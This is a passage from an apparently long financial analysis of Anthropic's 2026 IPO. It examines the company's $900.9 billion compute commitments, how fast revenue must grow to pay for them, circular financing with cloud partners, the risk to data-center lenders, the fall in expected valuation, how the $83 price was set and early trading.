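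Few companies have ever managed such a margin. Anthropic wouldn't need to if its profits kept growing quickly after 2027, since investors reasonably pay more than 25 times profit for a company growing faster than average. But this means that buyers at $83 a share were paying mostly for profit from 2028 onward.

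## Can Anthropic pay for the computing power it has ordered?

Before Anthropic can earn large profits from 2028 on, it has to pay for the computing power it has already ordered. About half of its $900.9 billion of compute commitments is due by the end of 2030. Anthropic can probably pay if its revenue grows by a little over a third each year, and the money from the IPO would let it keep paying through several much worse years. The smaller companies that borrow to build data centers for it are far less able to absorb a setback.

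### Why the reported total kept changing

The draft prospectus that leaked in September contained commitments of at least $518 billion. On 20 October *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the total could reach $750 billion, based on a later draft, but Dina (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 compute plans are ‘highly uncertain’, analyst says*, noted that this included deals Anthropic was still negotiating. Michael Parekh, a newsletter writer who used to work at Goldman Sachs, broke the figure down in *AI: Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX's AI Profit* (2026). About $450 billion was for cloud computing, more than $160 billion was for leasing Google's AI chips through the chip company Broadcom, and up to $150 billion more was for unsigned deals.

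The public filing of 26 October described the main contracts but left the total blank, so readers added them up. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gave the lowest total, while Parekh and Mowshowitz both estimated about $800 billion. Anthropic gave the total as $895.4 billion on 2 November and raised it to $900.9 billion on 10 November.

Some of the increase since the *Journal*'s report came from larger contracts, such as Microsoft's, which grew from $31 billion to $44.9 billion. The final total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in likely spending under agreements with no fixed price, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Including it would take the total above $1 trillion.

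### The largest contracts and the ways out of them

Five suppliers account for about 60% of the total.

| Supplier | Commitment | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google's chips) | about $161 billion | five years for each lease |
| Google's cloud business | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 to 2029 |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
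| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 |

SpaceX's contracts are so short that they have the highest annual cost relative to their total value. They could cost about $33 billion a year, nearly as much as the minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined.

Anthropic can't easily get out of those three minimums. If it uses less than it promised Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). It can leave the Amazon contract only if Amazon seriously breaches the terms and doesn't fix the breach. The Microsoft contract is slightly looser, since Anthropic can also cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered.

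According to Radar Digital, $213.8 billion of the commitments, or about a quarter, can be terminated or depend on conditions such as the supplier finding finance. Only $4.3 billion of that falls in the first twelve months, so Anthropic has some freedom to shrink its plans for later years but almost none to reduce its bills for 2027.

Anthropic's original SpaceX contract cost $1.25 billion a month, and either side could end it with 90 days' notice, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported. SpaceX, which develops rival models, could therefore take its chips back, and PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. The later SpaceX deals may have removed the right to cancel. Anthropic counts $4.3 billion of its first-year payments as cancellable or conditional, far less than the $15 billion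 that a year of the original contract costs.

Reselling unwanted capacity is a poor substitute for cancelling. SpaceX has shown that an AI developer can rent out spare chips during a shortage, but if Anthropic had spare chips, the most likely reason would be that demand for AI was lower than expected across the industry. Its competitors would then be trying to rent out chips too, and Anthropic would get much less for its capacity than it was paying.

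### The bill by year

Spread evenly until 2045, the commitments would cost about $47 billion a year, but the actual schedule is much steeper. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the amounts due by certain dates, from which the yearly averages can be calculated.

| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
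| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

The average for the last period is misleading because several of the biggest contracts end by 2036. Payments will probably be well above $30 billion a year in the early 2030s and then fall.

Anthropic's cash and the $118 billion it could raise from the share sales add up to about $250 billion. That is three and a half times the first year's bill but a little more than half of what is due by the end of 2030, and the rest has to come from customers.

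### How fast revenue has to grow

In the third quarter, computing took 58 cents of each dollar of revenue. Adjusted operating profit was 15 cents, so everything else cost about 27 cents, not counting pay in shares and donations. If those other costs stay at 27 cents, Anthropic can spend up to 73 cents of each dollar on its contracts without using its savings. For any period with revenue *R* and a computing bill *C*,

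shortfall = *C* − 0.73 × *R*

For the first year, *C* is $70.7 billion, so Anthropic needs revenue of about $97 billion to avoid a shortfall. At October's run rate of $81 billion, the shortfall would be about $12 billion, which Anthropic could easily cover from savings.

The table below applies the same calculation to the whole period from October 2026 to December 2030, when $451.6 billion is due. It starts from third-quarter revenue, an annual rate of about $68 billion, and assumes steady growth.

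| Revenue growth per year | Total revenue | Available for contracts | Shortfall or surplus | Left from $250 billion of savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20% | $181 billion | $132 billion | −$319 billion | nothing, and $70 billion unpaid |
| 0% | $288 billion | $210 billion | −$241 billion | $8 billion |
| 20% | $445 billion | $325 billion | −$127 billion | $123 billion |
| 36% | $617 billion | $451 billion | about zero | about $250 billion |
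| 60% | $974 billion | $711 billion | +$260 billion | about $510 billion |

Anthropic's revenue has to grow by about 36% a year to cover the contracts by itself. If revenue doesn't grow, the company has just enough to pay until the end of 2030, but it will then have almost no savings and another $449 billion to pay. If revenue shrinks, the money runs out sooner. The $118 billion from the share sales gives Anthropic some protection against a slowdown. Without it, revenue would have had to grow by about 19% a year for the company to keep paying until the end of 2030.

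These estimates are rough and probably too optimistic at both the highest and lowest growth rates in the table. If Anthropic grew by 60% a year, it would need more computing power than it has ordered, so it would have to spend much of its surplus on new contracts. If computing keeps taking 58 cents of each dollar, the present orders would match growth of about 48% a year. Mowshowitz expected Anthropic to need more than it had signed for. If Anthropic's sales stopped growing, it would probably also have to cut its prices.

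Price cuts are more dangerous than slow growth because they reduce revenue without reducing the cost of serving each request. Suppose Anthropic would break even with revenue growing by 36% a year, but competition forces it to charge 20% less throughout. If the lower prices don't increase usage and its other costs stay the same in dollars, Anthropic ends up about $124 billion short.

According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a conference in December 2025 that the company tries to avoid ordering too much computing power by planning around a low-growth case. It thinks there is only about a one-in-ten chance of doing worse. He also said it can't simply order less, because customers would go to competitors if it ran out of capacity. The table gives some support to his claim that Anthropic plans cautiously, provided that even a bad outcome includes some growth. But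 Anthropic signed most of its largest contracts after he spoke, and outsiders can't check its forecasts.

### Revenue has overtaken the cost of computing

The best evidence that Anthropic can afford its contracts is that its spending on computing has fallen sharply relative to its revenue. Parekh calculated that it spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. He called this the crossover, the point at which revenue overtakes computing costs.

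In the next quarter, the computing bill rose by 77% to $9.9 billion while revenue rose by 47%, so the cost of computing per dollar of revenue went from 48 cents back up to 58. About half of the bill was for short-term capacity. The cost per dollar of revenue should fall as long-term capacity replaces short-term capacity, but only if customers use the new capacity, because Anthropic has to pay for much of it either way.

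*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026) makes the most direct argument against the contracts, which is that Anthropic has promised to pay its suppliers for years, while many of its customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. About 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use. In June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of work that Anthropic hadn't yet delivered. Its commitments to suppliers are more than 80 times that amount.

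This mismatch between long commitments and customers who can leave is common in businesses that build ahead of demand. A supermarket chain can sign long leases, even though its shoppers could go elsewhere tomorrow, because it has thousands of shoppers who rarely all leave at once and years of experience of how much they buy. Anthropic has far less experience to go on and relies heavily on a few customers. It has tried to reduce the mismatch by offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimums.

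### A few customers, and three powerful partners

Anthropic's top five customers supplied a quarter of its revenue, and most of that seems to have come from two of them. According to the draft that Parekh discussed, two customers supplied about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. He added that some large customers, including Microsoft and Meta, had already cut their spending on Claude. If Anthropic lost a fifth of its revenue, or about $3.4 billion a quarter, and could not reduce its computing bill, the shortfall would be larger than its adjusted operating profit in the third quarter.

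Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply much of Anthropic's computing power, and their marketplaces bring in nearly half of its revenue. They also own stakes in Anthropic, use its models and sell competing ones. Forlini quotes Anthropic's warning that the three companies could put their own computing needs first and use what they learn from its business to compete with it. Anthropic has asked them for more capacity than they were willing to provide, which is one reason it has begun leasing and developing data centers itself.

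Nolan reports that Anthropic estimates 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. For the first nine months, that is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Better enforcement would reduce this income but free computing power for other customers.

### Following a dollar around the loop

Critics often accuse the AI industry of circular finance, in which a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. Several of Anthropic's deals have this form. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Microsoft promised in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia promised up to $10 billion, as Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. In April 2026, Amazon invested $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more, and Anthropic agreed to its ten-year contract with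 Amazon the same month.

Suppose Amazon pays $1 for new Anthropic stock and Anthropic spends the dollar on Amazon's cloud. If providing the computing costs Amazon 65 cents, Amazon reports $1 of extra revenue and 35 cents of extra profit. It also owns $1 of Anthropic stock, and can report another $1 of profit if later investors pay twice as much per share. Both companies look more successful even though no outside customer has bought anything.

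Now suppose that Anthropic uses the computing power to serve an outside business, which pays $1 for Claude through Amazon's marketplace. Amazon keeps about 16 cents, and Anthropic spends another 58 cents on computing. If Anthropic buys all of that computing from Amazon, Amazon ends up with about 74 cents. Money still moves in a circle, but this time it comes from a customer who gets something useful in return.

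That is the standard reply to the charge of circular finance, and Anthropic's accounts for 2026 support it. In the first nine months of the year, its revenue was $33.2 billion and its computing cost about $19 billion, so it could have paid for all its computing without investors' money. It could not have done so in 2025, when revenue was $4.6 billion and computing cost $7.3 billion.

The reply has two weaknesses. First, some of Anthropic's revenue comes from its own suppliers and from start-ups that pay for AI with their investors' money, so not all of it is evidence of lasting demand. Second, Anthropic will rely more on its suppliers' money as its bills grow. Its business partners agreed to buy $26 billion of stock alongside the IPO, which would cover more than a third of the first year's $70.7 billion. Forlini also lists $77 billion of potential financing from Broadcom, Google and Amazon.

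Loans from suppliers made the telecoms crash worse. Lucent, a network equipment maker, lent young telecoms companies money to buy its products. When customers such as Winstar went bankrupt in 2001, Lucent lost both the loans and the future sales. Amazon, Google and Microsoft take a similar risk by investing in Anthropic while selling it computing power, though they are much richer and more diversified than Lucent was.

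Outsiders also have difficulty seeing how much money is moving between Anthropic and its partners. *Adding it Up* (2026), from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and identified eighteen relationships between the companies. Anthropic and the partner named each other in only four. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same convertible notes differed by $15.7 billion.

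### How a shortfall would reach the lenders

Anthropic's largest suppliers could survive losing its business, but the loss would hurt them. Anthropic's contract with Amazon equals about 19% of Amazon's unfilled cloud orders at the end of September. If Anthropic got into financial trouble, Amazon would probably rather let it pay some bills late or in shares than force it into bankruptcy, which would destroy the remaining orders and much of the value of Amazon's stake. Payment in shares would leave existing shareholders owning a smaller part of Anthropic.

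Companies such as CoreWeave are much more exposed. They borrow to buy chips and fit out data centers, then repay the loans from the rent their customers pay. Cape Fear Advisors put CoreWeave's contract with Anthropic at a reported $6.8 billion, less than 1% of Anthropic's commitments. TeraWulf, which began as a bitcoin miner, signed a 20-year lease with Anthropic, worth about $19 billion, for a campus in Kentucky (Chen, 2026, *TeraWulf signs 20-year Anthropic AI infrastructure lease worth US$19B*).

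Suppose one of these companies spends $10 billion on a data center and borrows $8 billion of it at 9% interest, to be repaid over five years. It owes its lenders about $2.06 billion a year. If rent brings in $2.6 billion a year after running costs, the company keeps $540 million. If that income fell by more than 21%, the company could not cover its loan payments. The lenders could take the chips, but if many data centers were in trouble at once, the chips would be worth much less than the loans.

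Stronger companies protect some lenders against losses. In June the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging about $36 billion of debt for a separate company that would buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes $31 billion of senior notes, with Broadcom promising to cover some of the loss if the chips fell in value, and $4.5 billion of riskier notes. Forkast notes that the senior lenders were relying on Broadcom's credit instead of Anthropic's. This shifts risk to Broadcom, which would face those claims just as its own sales of AI chips were falling.

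By Parekh's count, at least 47 large American data center projects had been delayed, withdrawn or blocked by October. A late data center hurts Anthropic's growth but can ease its finances, because Anthropic owes much of the money only as suppliers deliver the capacity. The builder, however, owes interest whether or not it has a finished building to rent out.

These companies can suffer long before Anthropic misses a payment. Most need new loans to keep building, so they are in trouble as soon as lenders lose confidence or ask for higher interest. 吕 explained that such companies can struggle to raise money even while the use of AI is still growing. On 14 October, when Anthropic gave investors third-quarter revenue that showed slower growth, CoreWeave's shares fell by 15.5%, and those of Nebius, another company that rents out AI chips, fell by 10.1%. Anthropic's slower growth was only part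 of the reason, because higher-than-expected American inflation that day had also raised fears about interest rates.

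## Why did the expected valuation fall from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion?

In mid-October, investors lowered the valuation they expected for Anthropic, mainly because its revenue was growing more slowly than they had hoped. When AI shares fell sharply on 5 November, some investors talked of a valuation of $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, and one suggested about $1 trillion. Heavy orders for the IPO then brought the offer price back to the equivalent of a $1.5 trillion valuation. A drop of less than four percentage points in expected yearly growth is enough to explain the whole fall from $2 trillion, so the fall is poor evidence that a bubble was bursting.

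### Targets, opinions and prices

Anthropic did not put a valuation on itself during the IPO. It left the price and number of shares blank in the prospectus it published on 26 October. On 10 November it filled them in, with 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but gave no total valuation (Anthropic, 2026). Apart from the $965 billion at which private investors valued the company in May, every earlier figure came from people talking to reporters.

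The reports disagree about whether the $2 trillion figure came from Anthropic or from investors. Parekh called it an "ask" in August, which suggests the company had demanded it. *Anthropic's third quarter results* (Shao, 2026) still described $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion as the range Anthropic was seeking. The *Financial Times* attributed the figure to investors' expectations over the summer, according to *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026).

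The lower figure comes from a Reuters report of 15 October, Vinn and Sen (2026), *Exclusive-Investors temper Anthropic IPO valuation expectations over revenue growth slowdown, sources say*. Three anonymous sources told Reuters that some investors at the previous day's meeting had discussed a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, down from the roughly $2 trillion investors had previously expected. Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Rapid But Slowing Growth Could Weigh on IPO Valuation*, separately reported that some of those present expected Anthropic to restrain its target.

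Within three weeks, the press was treating the investors' figure as the company's own target. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic may need to cut IPO ambitions as investors balk* described $1.5 trillion as the valuation Anthropic "had been targeting". That article and The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic IPO faces valuation cut after $2.5 trillion rout* both repeated a *Wall Street Journal* report of 5 November, in which one large investor suggested a valuation closer to $1 trillion. Bloomberg then reported that investors were discussing $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Sets Preliminary $70-to-$78 IPO Range, Targets $1.02 Trillion Valuation* (2026).

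*Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) and *Anthropic's lower-than-expected IPO valuation might not top SpaceX* (Forlini, 2026) also give valuations for the price range.

| Date in 2026 | Valuation | What it was | Shares counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | $965 billion | Price private investors paid | Not stated, probably fully diluted | Anthropic |
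| Summer to early October | about $2 trillion | Investors' expectation, or Anthropic's target | Not stated | Vinn and Sen |
| 14 October | about $1.5 trillion | Opinion of some investors | Not stated | Vinn and Sen |
| 5 November | closer to $1 trillion | Opinion of one investor | Not stated | The Jerusalem Post |
| Early November | $1.2–1.3 trillion | Opinion of some investors | Not stated, probably fully diluted | EconoTimes |
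| 10 November | $0.92–1.02 trillion | Anthropic's range of $70–78 a share | 13.1 billion issued | Bot Mutiny |
| 10 November | $1.26–1.41 trillion | The same range | about 18 billion, fully diluted | Forlini |
| 18 November | $1.11 trillion | Offer price of $83 a share | 13.4 billion issued | Calculated |
| 18 November | $1.49 trillion | The same price | about 18 billion, fully diluted | Dina |

Of these figures, only the May round and the $83 reflect actual share purchases. The investors quoted in October and November mostly hoped to buy, so they had a reason to talk the price down. Vinn and Sen's report is somewhat stronger evidence because their group also included current shareholders, who don't benefit from a lower valuation of the shares they already own.

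### Three valuations for one price range

On 10 November, news outlets reported different valuations for the same price range of $70 to $78 a share. *Anthropic targets valuation around $1T in blockbuster AI IPO, below initial expectation* (Sorace, 2026) reported up to $1.02 trillion. *Anthropic seeks $70 to $78 a share in new IPO filing* (ABC News, 2026) reported about $1.3 trillion, and *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* (Nolan, 2026) specified a fully diluted valuation of up to $1.4 trillion. Parekh pointed out that the highest and lowest figures could both be right, because the lower one leaves out employees' stock options and restricted stock.

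Bot Mutiny lists the share counts in the filing, which mostly confirm this. An option lets an employee buy a share at a fixed price. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give an employee a share after they have worked for a certain time.

| Shares counted | Number | Value at $70 | Value at $78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued, after the offering | 13.09 billion | $0.92 trillion | $1.02 trillion |
| With options | 14.86 billion | $1.04 trillion | $1.16 trillion |
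| With restricted stock units as well | 15.93 billion | $1.12 trillion | $1.24 trillion |
| Implied by the $1.26–1.41 trillion in the press | about 18 billion | $1.26 trillion | $1.41 trillion |

Options and stock units explain a little under 60% of the gap, which leaves 2.1 billion shares, worth about $160 billion at $78 each, to account for. The count of issued shares probably already includes the $26 billion of stock for Anthropic's business partners, which Bot Mutiny suggested might be missing. Anthropic later added 155 million shares to the offering and the banks took another 147 million, which raises the count from 13.09 billion to 13.39 billion. That is about the 13.4 billion issued after the sale, without adding the partners' 313 million. More likely, the press figure counts shares set aside for future staff awards, since companies usually create such a pool when they list.

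The fully diluted figure is safer for judging whether $83 is expensive, because employees will eventually claim their part of the profits. It overstates the price a little, since employees pay for the shares they get through options and some will leave before they receive their shares.

Mixing the two counts produced misleading comparisons. EconoTimes compared the $1.02 trillion with the $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion that investors had discussed, which made Anthropic appear to be asking for much less than investors had in mind. But the investors' figure was almost certainly fully diluted, because on issued shares it would have meant $92 to $99 a share. On a fully diluted basis, Anthropic's range was $1.26 trillion to $1.41 trillion, mostly above the investors' figure.

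At 18 billion shares, a $2 trillion valuation would have been about $111 a share, and $1.5 trillion about $83. The investor who suggested $1 trillion may have meant $56 a share. If that investor was counting only issued shares, the price would have been $76, well inside the price range Anthropic chose five days later.

### What slower growth does to a price

The expected $2 trillion valuation was high even by the standards of Anthropic's private investors. Dividing each valuation by the latest run-rate revenue gives the price per dollar of revenue. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed a run rate of $47 billion in May.

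| Date in 2026 | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Valuation ÷ run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
| August | $2 trillion | $65 billion | 31 |
| 18 November | $1.49 trillion | $81 billion | 18 |

Private investors in May paid more for each dollar of revenue than public investors did in November. Between May and August, Anthropic's revenue run rate rose by 38%, while the valuation people talked about more than doubled. That jump makes sense only if people expected extraordinary growth to continue, and in mid-October they learned that growth had slowed.

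Working backwards from a valuation shows how much growth it requires. Suppose investors want a return of 10% a year, and Anthropic pays no dividends and issues no new shares. After ten years the company has to be worth 2.59 times what they paid. Suppose also that it then trades at 25 times its yearly profit and keeps 30% of its revenue as profit. The revenue it needs in the tenth year is

*R* = 2.59 × *V* / (25 × 0.30)

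where *V* is the valuation today. The table below starts from yearly revenue of $67 billion, which is four times the third-quarter figure investors heard on 14 October.

| Valuation today | Value in ten years | Profit needed | Revenue needed | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $2.6 trillion | $104 billion | $346 billion | 17.8% |
| $1.25 trillion | $3.2 trillion | $130 billion | $432 billion | 20.5% |
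| $1.5 trillion | $3.9 trillion | $156 billion | $519 billion | 22.7% |
| $2 trillion | $5.2 trillion | $207 billion | $692 billion | 26.3% |

An investor who lowered their forecast of annual growth from 26% to 23%, and changed no other assumption, would have cut their valuation from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. Nobody can forecast ten years of growth to within three percentage points, especially for a company whose quarterly growth had just dropped from 144% to 45%.

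A single disappointing quarter can produce the same cut. Suppose investors had expected third-quarter revenue of $22.4 billion, almost double the second quarter's. Some may well have hoped for that much, since revenue had more than doubled the quarter before. The actual figure was $16.8 billion, 25% less. If investors left their forecasts of later growth unchanged, their revenue forecasts for every later year would also fall by 25%, and so would the valuation.

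Other explanations need larger changes. If expected growth stayed the same, investors would have to demand a return of about 13% a year instead of 10% for the valuation to fall from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. Worries about interest rates and AI companies' debts were probably raising the return investors demanded in October, but hardly by three percentage points in a few days.

The calculation is sensitive to its other assumptions too. For a valuation of $1.5 trillion, changing one at a time gives:

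| Assumption changed | Revenue needed | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $519 billion | 22.7% |
| Profit margin of 40% | $389 billion | 19.2% |
| Profit margin of 20% | $778 billion | 27.8% |
| Return of 12% a year | $621 billion | 24.9% |
| Number of shares grows by 2% a year | $632 billion | 25.2% |

With a profit margin of 20%, Anthropic would have to grow faster to justify a $1.5 trillion valuation than it would with a margin of 30% to justify $2 trillion. Investors in October reacted mostly to revenue, but the profit margin deserved at least as much attention. The last row also matters, because Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares and will presumably keep issuing them.

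### The market fall of 5 November

On 5 November the companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost about $2.5 trillion in market value. The Jerusalem Post reported that the midterm elections two days earlier had strengthened politicians skeptical of the AI industry's rapid expansion, and that voters had approved restrictions that could make data centers harder to build. The next Monday Nvidia's shares dropped another 4%. According to Nolan, its board had opened an investigation after reports that a Chinese intelligence operation had targeted its chief executive.

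Three large investors who planned to buy Anthropic shares told the *Journal* that the valuation would probably have to come down. One prospective buyer suggested raising about $80 billion instead of $100 billion. Another raised the possibility of a delay, but that was also risky, because funds with losses might be no more eager to buy into a giant AI listing a few months later. Vinn and Sen noted that by mid-October the data center operator SB Energy had already delayed its listing and the nuclear company Holtec had withdrawn its own.

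The market fall does not explain the first cut in Anthropic's valuation, since investors were already discussing $1.5 trillion three weeks earlier. It could explain the further drop to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion, a range whose midpoint is about 17% below $1.5 trillion. If shares in listed AI companies fall, investors will want to pay less for a new one too. Limits on new data centers could also slow Anthropic's growth directly. Aman Verjee of Practical Venture Capital told Forlini that the political setbacks in states where companies were building data centers, notably Texas, Georgia and Ohio, had reduced enthusiasm.

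But AI shares had not recovered when Anthropic set its price. On 18 November the Nasdaq 100 was still 13% below its early October peak, according to Dina. If the $2 trillion valuation had fallen by the same proportion, it would have been $1.74 trillion. The general decline in technology shares therefore explains at most about half of the fall to $1.5 trillion. Something other than a market recovery must also have raised the valuation in the second week of November.

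### How the banks arrived at $83

Banks usually price an IPO by bookbuilding. They sound out large investors and compare the company with listed companies, and the company then publishes a price range. During the roadshow, a week or so of meetings, investors tell the banks how many shares they want and the highest price they would pay. The banks add up these orders, agree on a final price with the company the evening before trading starts, and decide how many shares each investor gets.

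Suppose a company is selling 100 shares and the banks receive these orders:

| Price | Shares investors would buy at that price |
|---|---|
| $95 | 60 |
| $90 | 110 |
| $83 | 300 |
| $78 | 700 |

The banks could sell every share at $90, but they will often choose something like $83. They want to be able to pick buyers who will keep the shares, and they want the price to rise when trading starts. A lower price also rewards investors for being truthful about how much they would pay. If funds expected the banks to charge them the highest price they said they would pay, they would all pretend to be less interested.

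A low price costs the existing owners little if they sell only a small part of the company. Anthropic sold about 1.1 billion new shares in the IPO. If it had charged $93 a share instead of $83, it would have raised another $11 billion, or 0.7% of its fully diluted valuation. A poorly received IPO would have cost it much more, because it may need to sell shares again to pay for computing power.

On 9 November a representative emailed banks a version of Anthropic's filing that offered about 867 million shares at $70 to $80 each, and soon afterwards wrote that the pricing details were wrong. According to Bot Mutiny, The Information reported that outside lawyers had sent the wrong documents. The terms Anthropic filed the next day would have raised at most $64.4 billion, about $5 billion less than the maximum under the withdrawn terms.

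Some venture capitalists thought the range was deliberately low. Lior Prosor of the firm Deep33 told Forlini it was a "smart pricing strategy" that gave nervous investors room to profit. Darian Shirazi of Gradient said that shares that fall after an IPO usually bring months of bad press. On 10 November their opinion alone was weak evidence, because a company with weak demand would welcome the same explanation. But by Sunday 15 November, investors had asked for nearly seven times as many shares as Anthropic was offering, which supported their view. Two days later Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO set to price at the top of its range*, expected a price at or above $78.

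Orders of that size exaggerate demand. A fund that wants 1 million shares and expects to receive a seventh of its order will ask for 7 million. If every fund reasoned this way, orders for seven times the shares on offer would reflect just enough real demand to sell them all. There is much better evidence of demand in the fact that Anthropic raised both the price and the number of shares and still sold everything. The sale raised $81.3 billion, 26% more than it would have at the top of the published range.

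October's revenue was probably the main reason for the change of mood. Some investors had told the *Journal* they did not want to assume a large cut before seeing the October results. On 10 November, Anthropic published a run rate of $81 billion, up from $71 billion at the end of September. If investors thought Anthropic was worth $1.25 trillion on September's run rate, the same multiple of October's gives $1.43 trillion, most of the way to the final $1.49 trillion. The *Journal* had reported a run rate above $80 billion on 5 November, but its source was unnamed, and investors could rely more on a figure in a filing.

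The doubters and the buyers were also different people, and a few investors who think a price is too high cannot lower it if enough others are willing to pay. Parekh reports that Anthropic set aside about 20% of the offering for individual investors, compared with the usual 5% to 10%. At the offering's final size, that is about $16 billion of shares for people who mostly have no part in negotiating the price. Many professionals stayed away or advised others to. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the British wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, called the valuation "too rich for our tastes" in Krudy (2026), *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*. The investor Ken Fisher said that people can often buy a company's shares more cheaply long after its IPO.

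The sale grew again after pricing. Banks commonly sell 15% more shares than the basic offering. If the price falls, they support it by buying the extra shares back in the market. Otherwise, they buy them from the company at the offer price. Anthropic (2026) reported on 20 November that its banks had bought all 147 million extra shares from it. That raised the IPO to $93.5 billion and the total, including $26 billion from business partners, to $119.5 billion. Anthropic received about $117.6 billion of this before fees, and the rest went to shareholders who sold in the IPO.

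### Was $1.5 trillion a reasonable price?

Outside estimates mostly suggest that $1.5 trillion was high but not absurd. In June the forecasting company FutureSearch predicted Anthropic's market value at the end of its first day of trading. BitMEX's *Anthropic IPO Date, Price, and Valuation* gives FutureSearch's median forecast as $1.10 trillion, with a low case of about $750 billion and a high case of $1.7 trillion. Market value normally counts only issued shares, and by that measure the offer price valued Anthropic at $1.11 trillion, almost exactly the median. But FutureSearch was forecasting what investors would pay, which may differ from what the company is worth.

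Jay Ritter, the finance professor who tracks American IPOs, was more doubtful. He told Shao that only 14 of 4,110 IPOs between 1980 and 2024 were priced at more than 40 times the company's revenue over the previous year, and that those 14 returned less on average than the wider market. Anthropic's revenue over the four quarters to September was about $35.3 billion, which put its fully diluted valuation at 42 times revenue.

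Fourteen companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and Anthropic may not belong in that group. Ritter's published tables of technology IPOs count only issued shares, and on that basis Anthropic's price was 31 times revenue. R&D World gives multiples of 27.8 for Amazon's IPO in 1997 and 7.3 for Uber's in 2019, and its figures imply 28 for Facebook's in 2012. Anthropic was somewhat more expensive relative to revenue than Amazon or Facebook, and was growing much faster than Facebook had been.

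Ritter also said that to justify a valuation above $1.4 trillion, a company needs a path to at least $100 billion a year in after-tax profit, which only a handful of companies have ever earned. At 25 times profit, a company earning $100 billion is worth $2.5 trillion. An investor who bought at a $1.4 trillion valuation would get a 10% yearly return if Anthropic reached that level in about six years. If it took longer, Anthropic would have to earn more to give the same return.

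Looking that far ahead is normal for such a young company. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University known for publishing his valuations, also looked a decade ahead when he valued Anthropic on 28 October. One way to check a ten-year forecast is to see whether other companies have achieved similar results. The table below follows four of the most successful companies in history for ten years, starting when their revenue was close to Anthropic's.

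| Company | Revenue at the start | Ten years later | Growth per year | Profit margin at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2013–2023 | $74 billion | $575 billion | 22.7% | 5% |
| Alphabet, 2014–2024 | $66 billion | $350 billion | 18.2% | 29% |
| Apple, 2010–2020 | $65 billion | $275 billion | 15.5% | 21% |
| Microsoft, 2010–2020 | $62 billion | $143 billion | 8.6% | 31% |
| Anthropic at $1.5 trillion | $67 billion | $519 billion | 22.7% | 30% |

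Amazon grew exactly as fast as Anthropic has to, but kept only 5 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, mostly because selling and delivering goods is expensive. Microsoft and Alphabet had the necessary profit margins but grew too slowly. To justify a $1.5 trillion valuation on these assumptions, Anthropic has to combine Amazon's growth with Alphabet's profitability, which none of the four companies managed. The table includes only successful companies, so it makes such growth look more common than it is.

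Anthropic's one advantage over all of them is that it was growing far faster when the ten years began. If its revenue doubles to $134 billion in the first year, it needs to grow only about 16% a year for the other nine, less than Alphabet achieved. A buyer at $83 was therefore relying heavily on one more exceptional year, followed by nine years of growth that a few very good companies have matched. The 30% margin is harder to defend, because Anthropic's adjusted margin in the third quarter was 15%, even before tax and without counting the shares it pays its staff.

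## Did the listing and its aftermath bear the warnings out?

Anthropic's shares closed at about $126 on Friday 4 December 2026, roughly 52% above the IPO price. Nine days earlier they had traded as low as $73.85, 11% below the IPO price. Such swings are poor evidence either for or against a bubble in Anthropic's shares. The heavy fall in AI shares across the wider market that autumn is better evidence for the October warnings, but several of its causes had little to do with overpricing.

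### Eleven days of trading

Anthropic's shares first traded on 19 November at $111.50, 34% above the $83 offer price, and reached $115.10 within minutes. On a fully diluted basis, the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion, the valuation investors had given up on in October. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026), the price was back near $97 half an hour after the opening and closed at $97.17. That left investors who had received shares in the IPO up 17% and those who bought at the opening down 13%.

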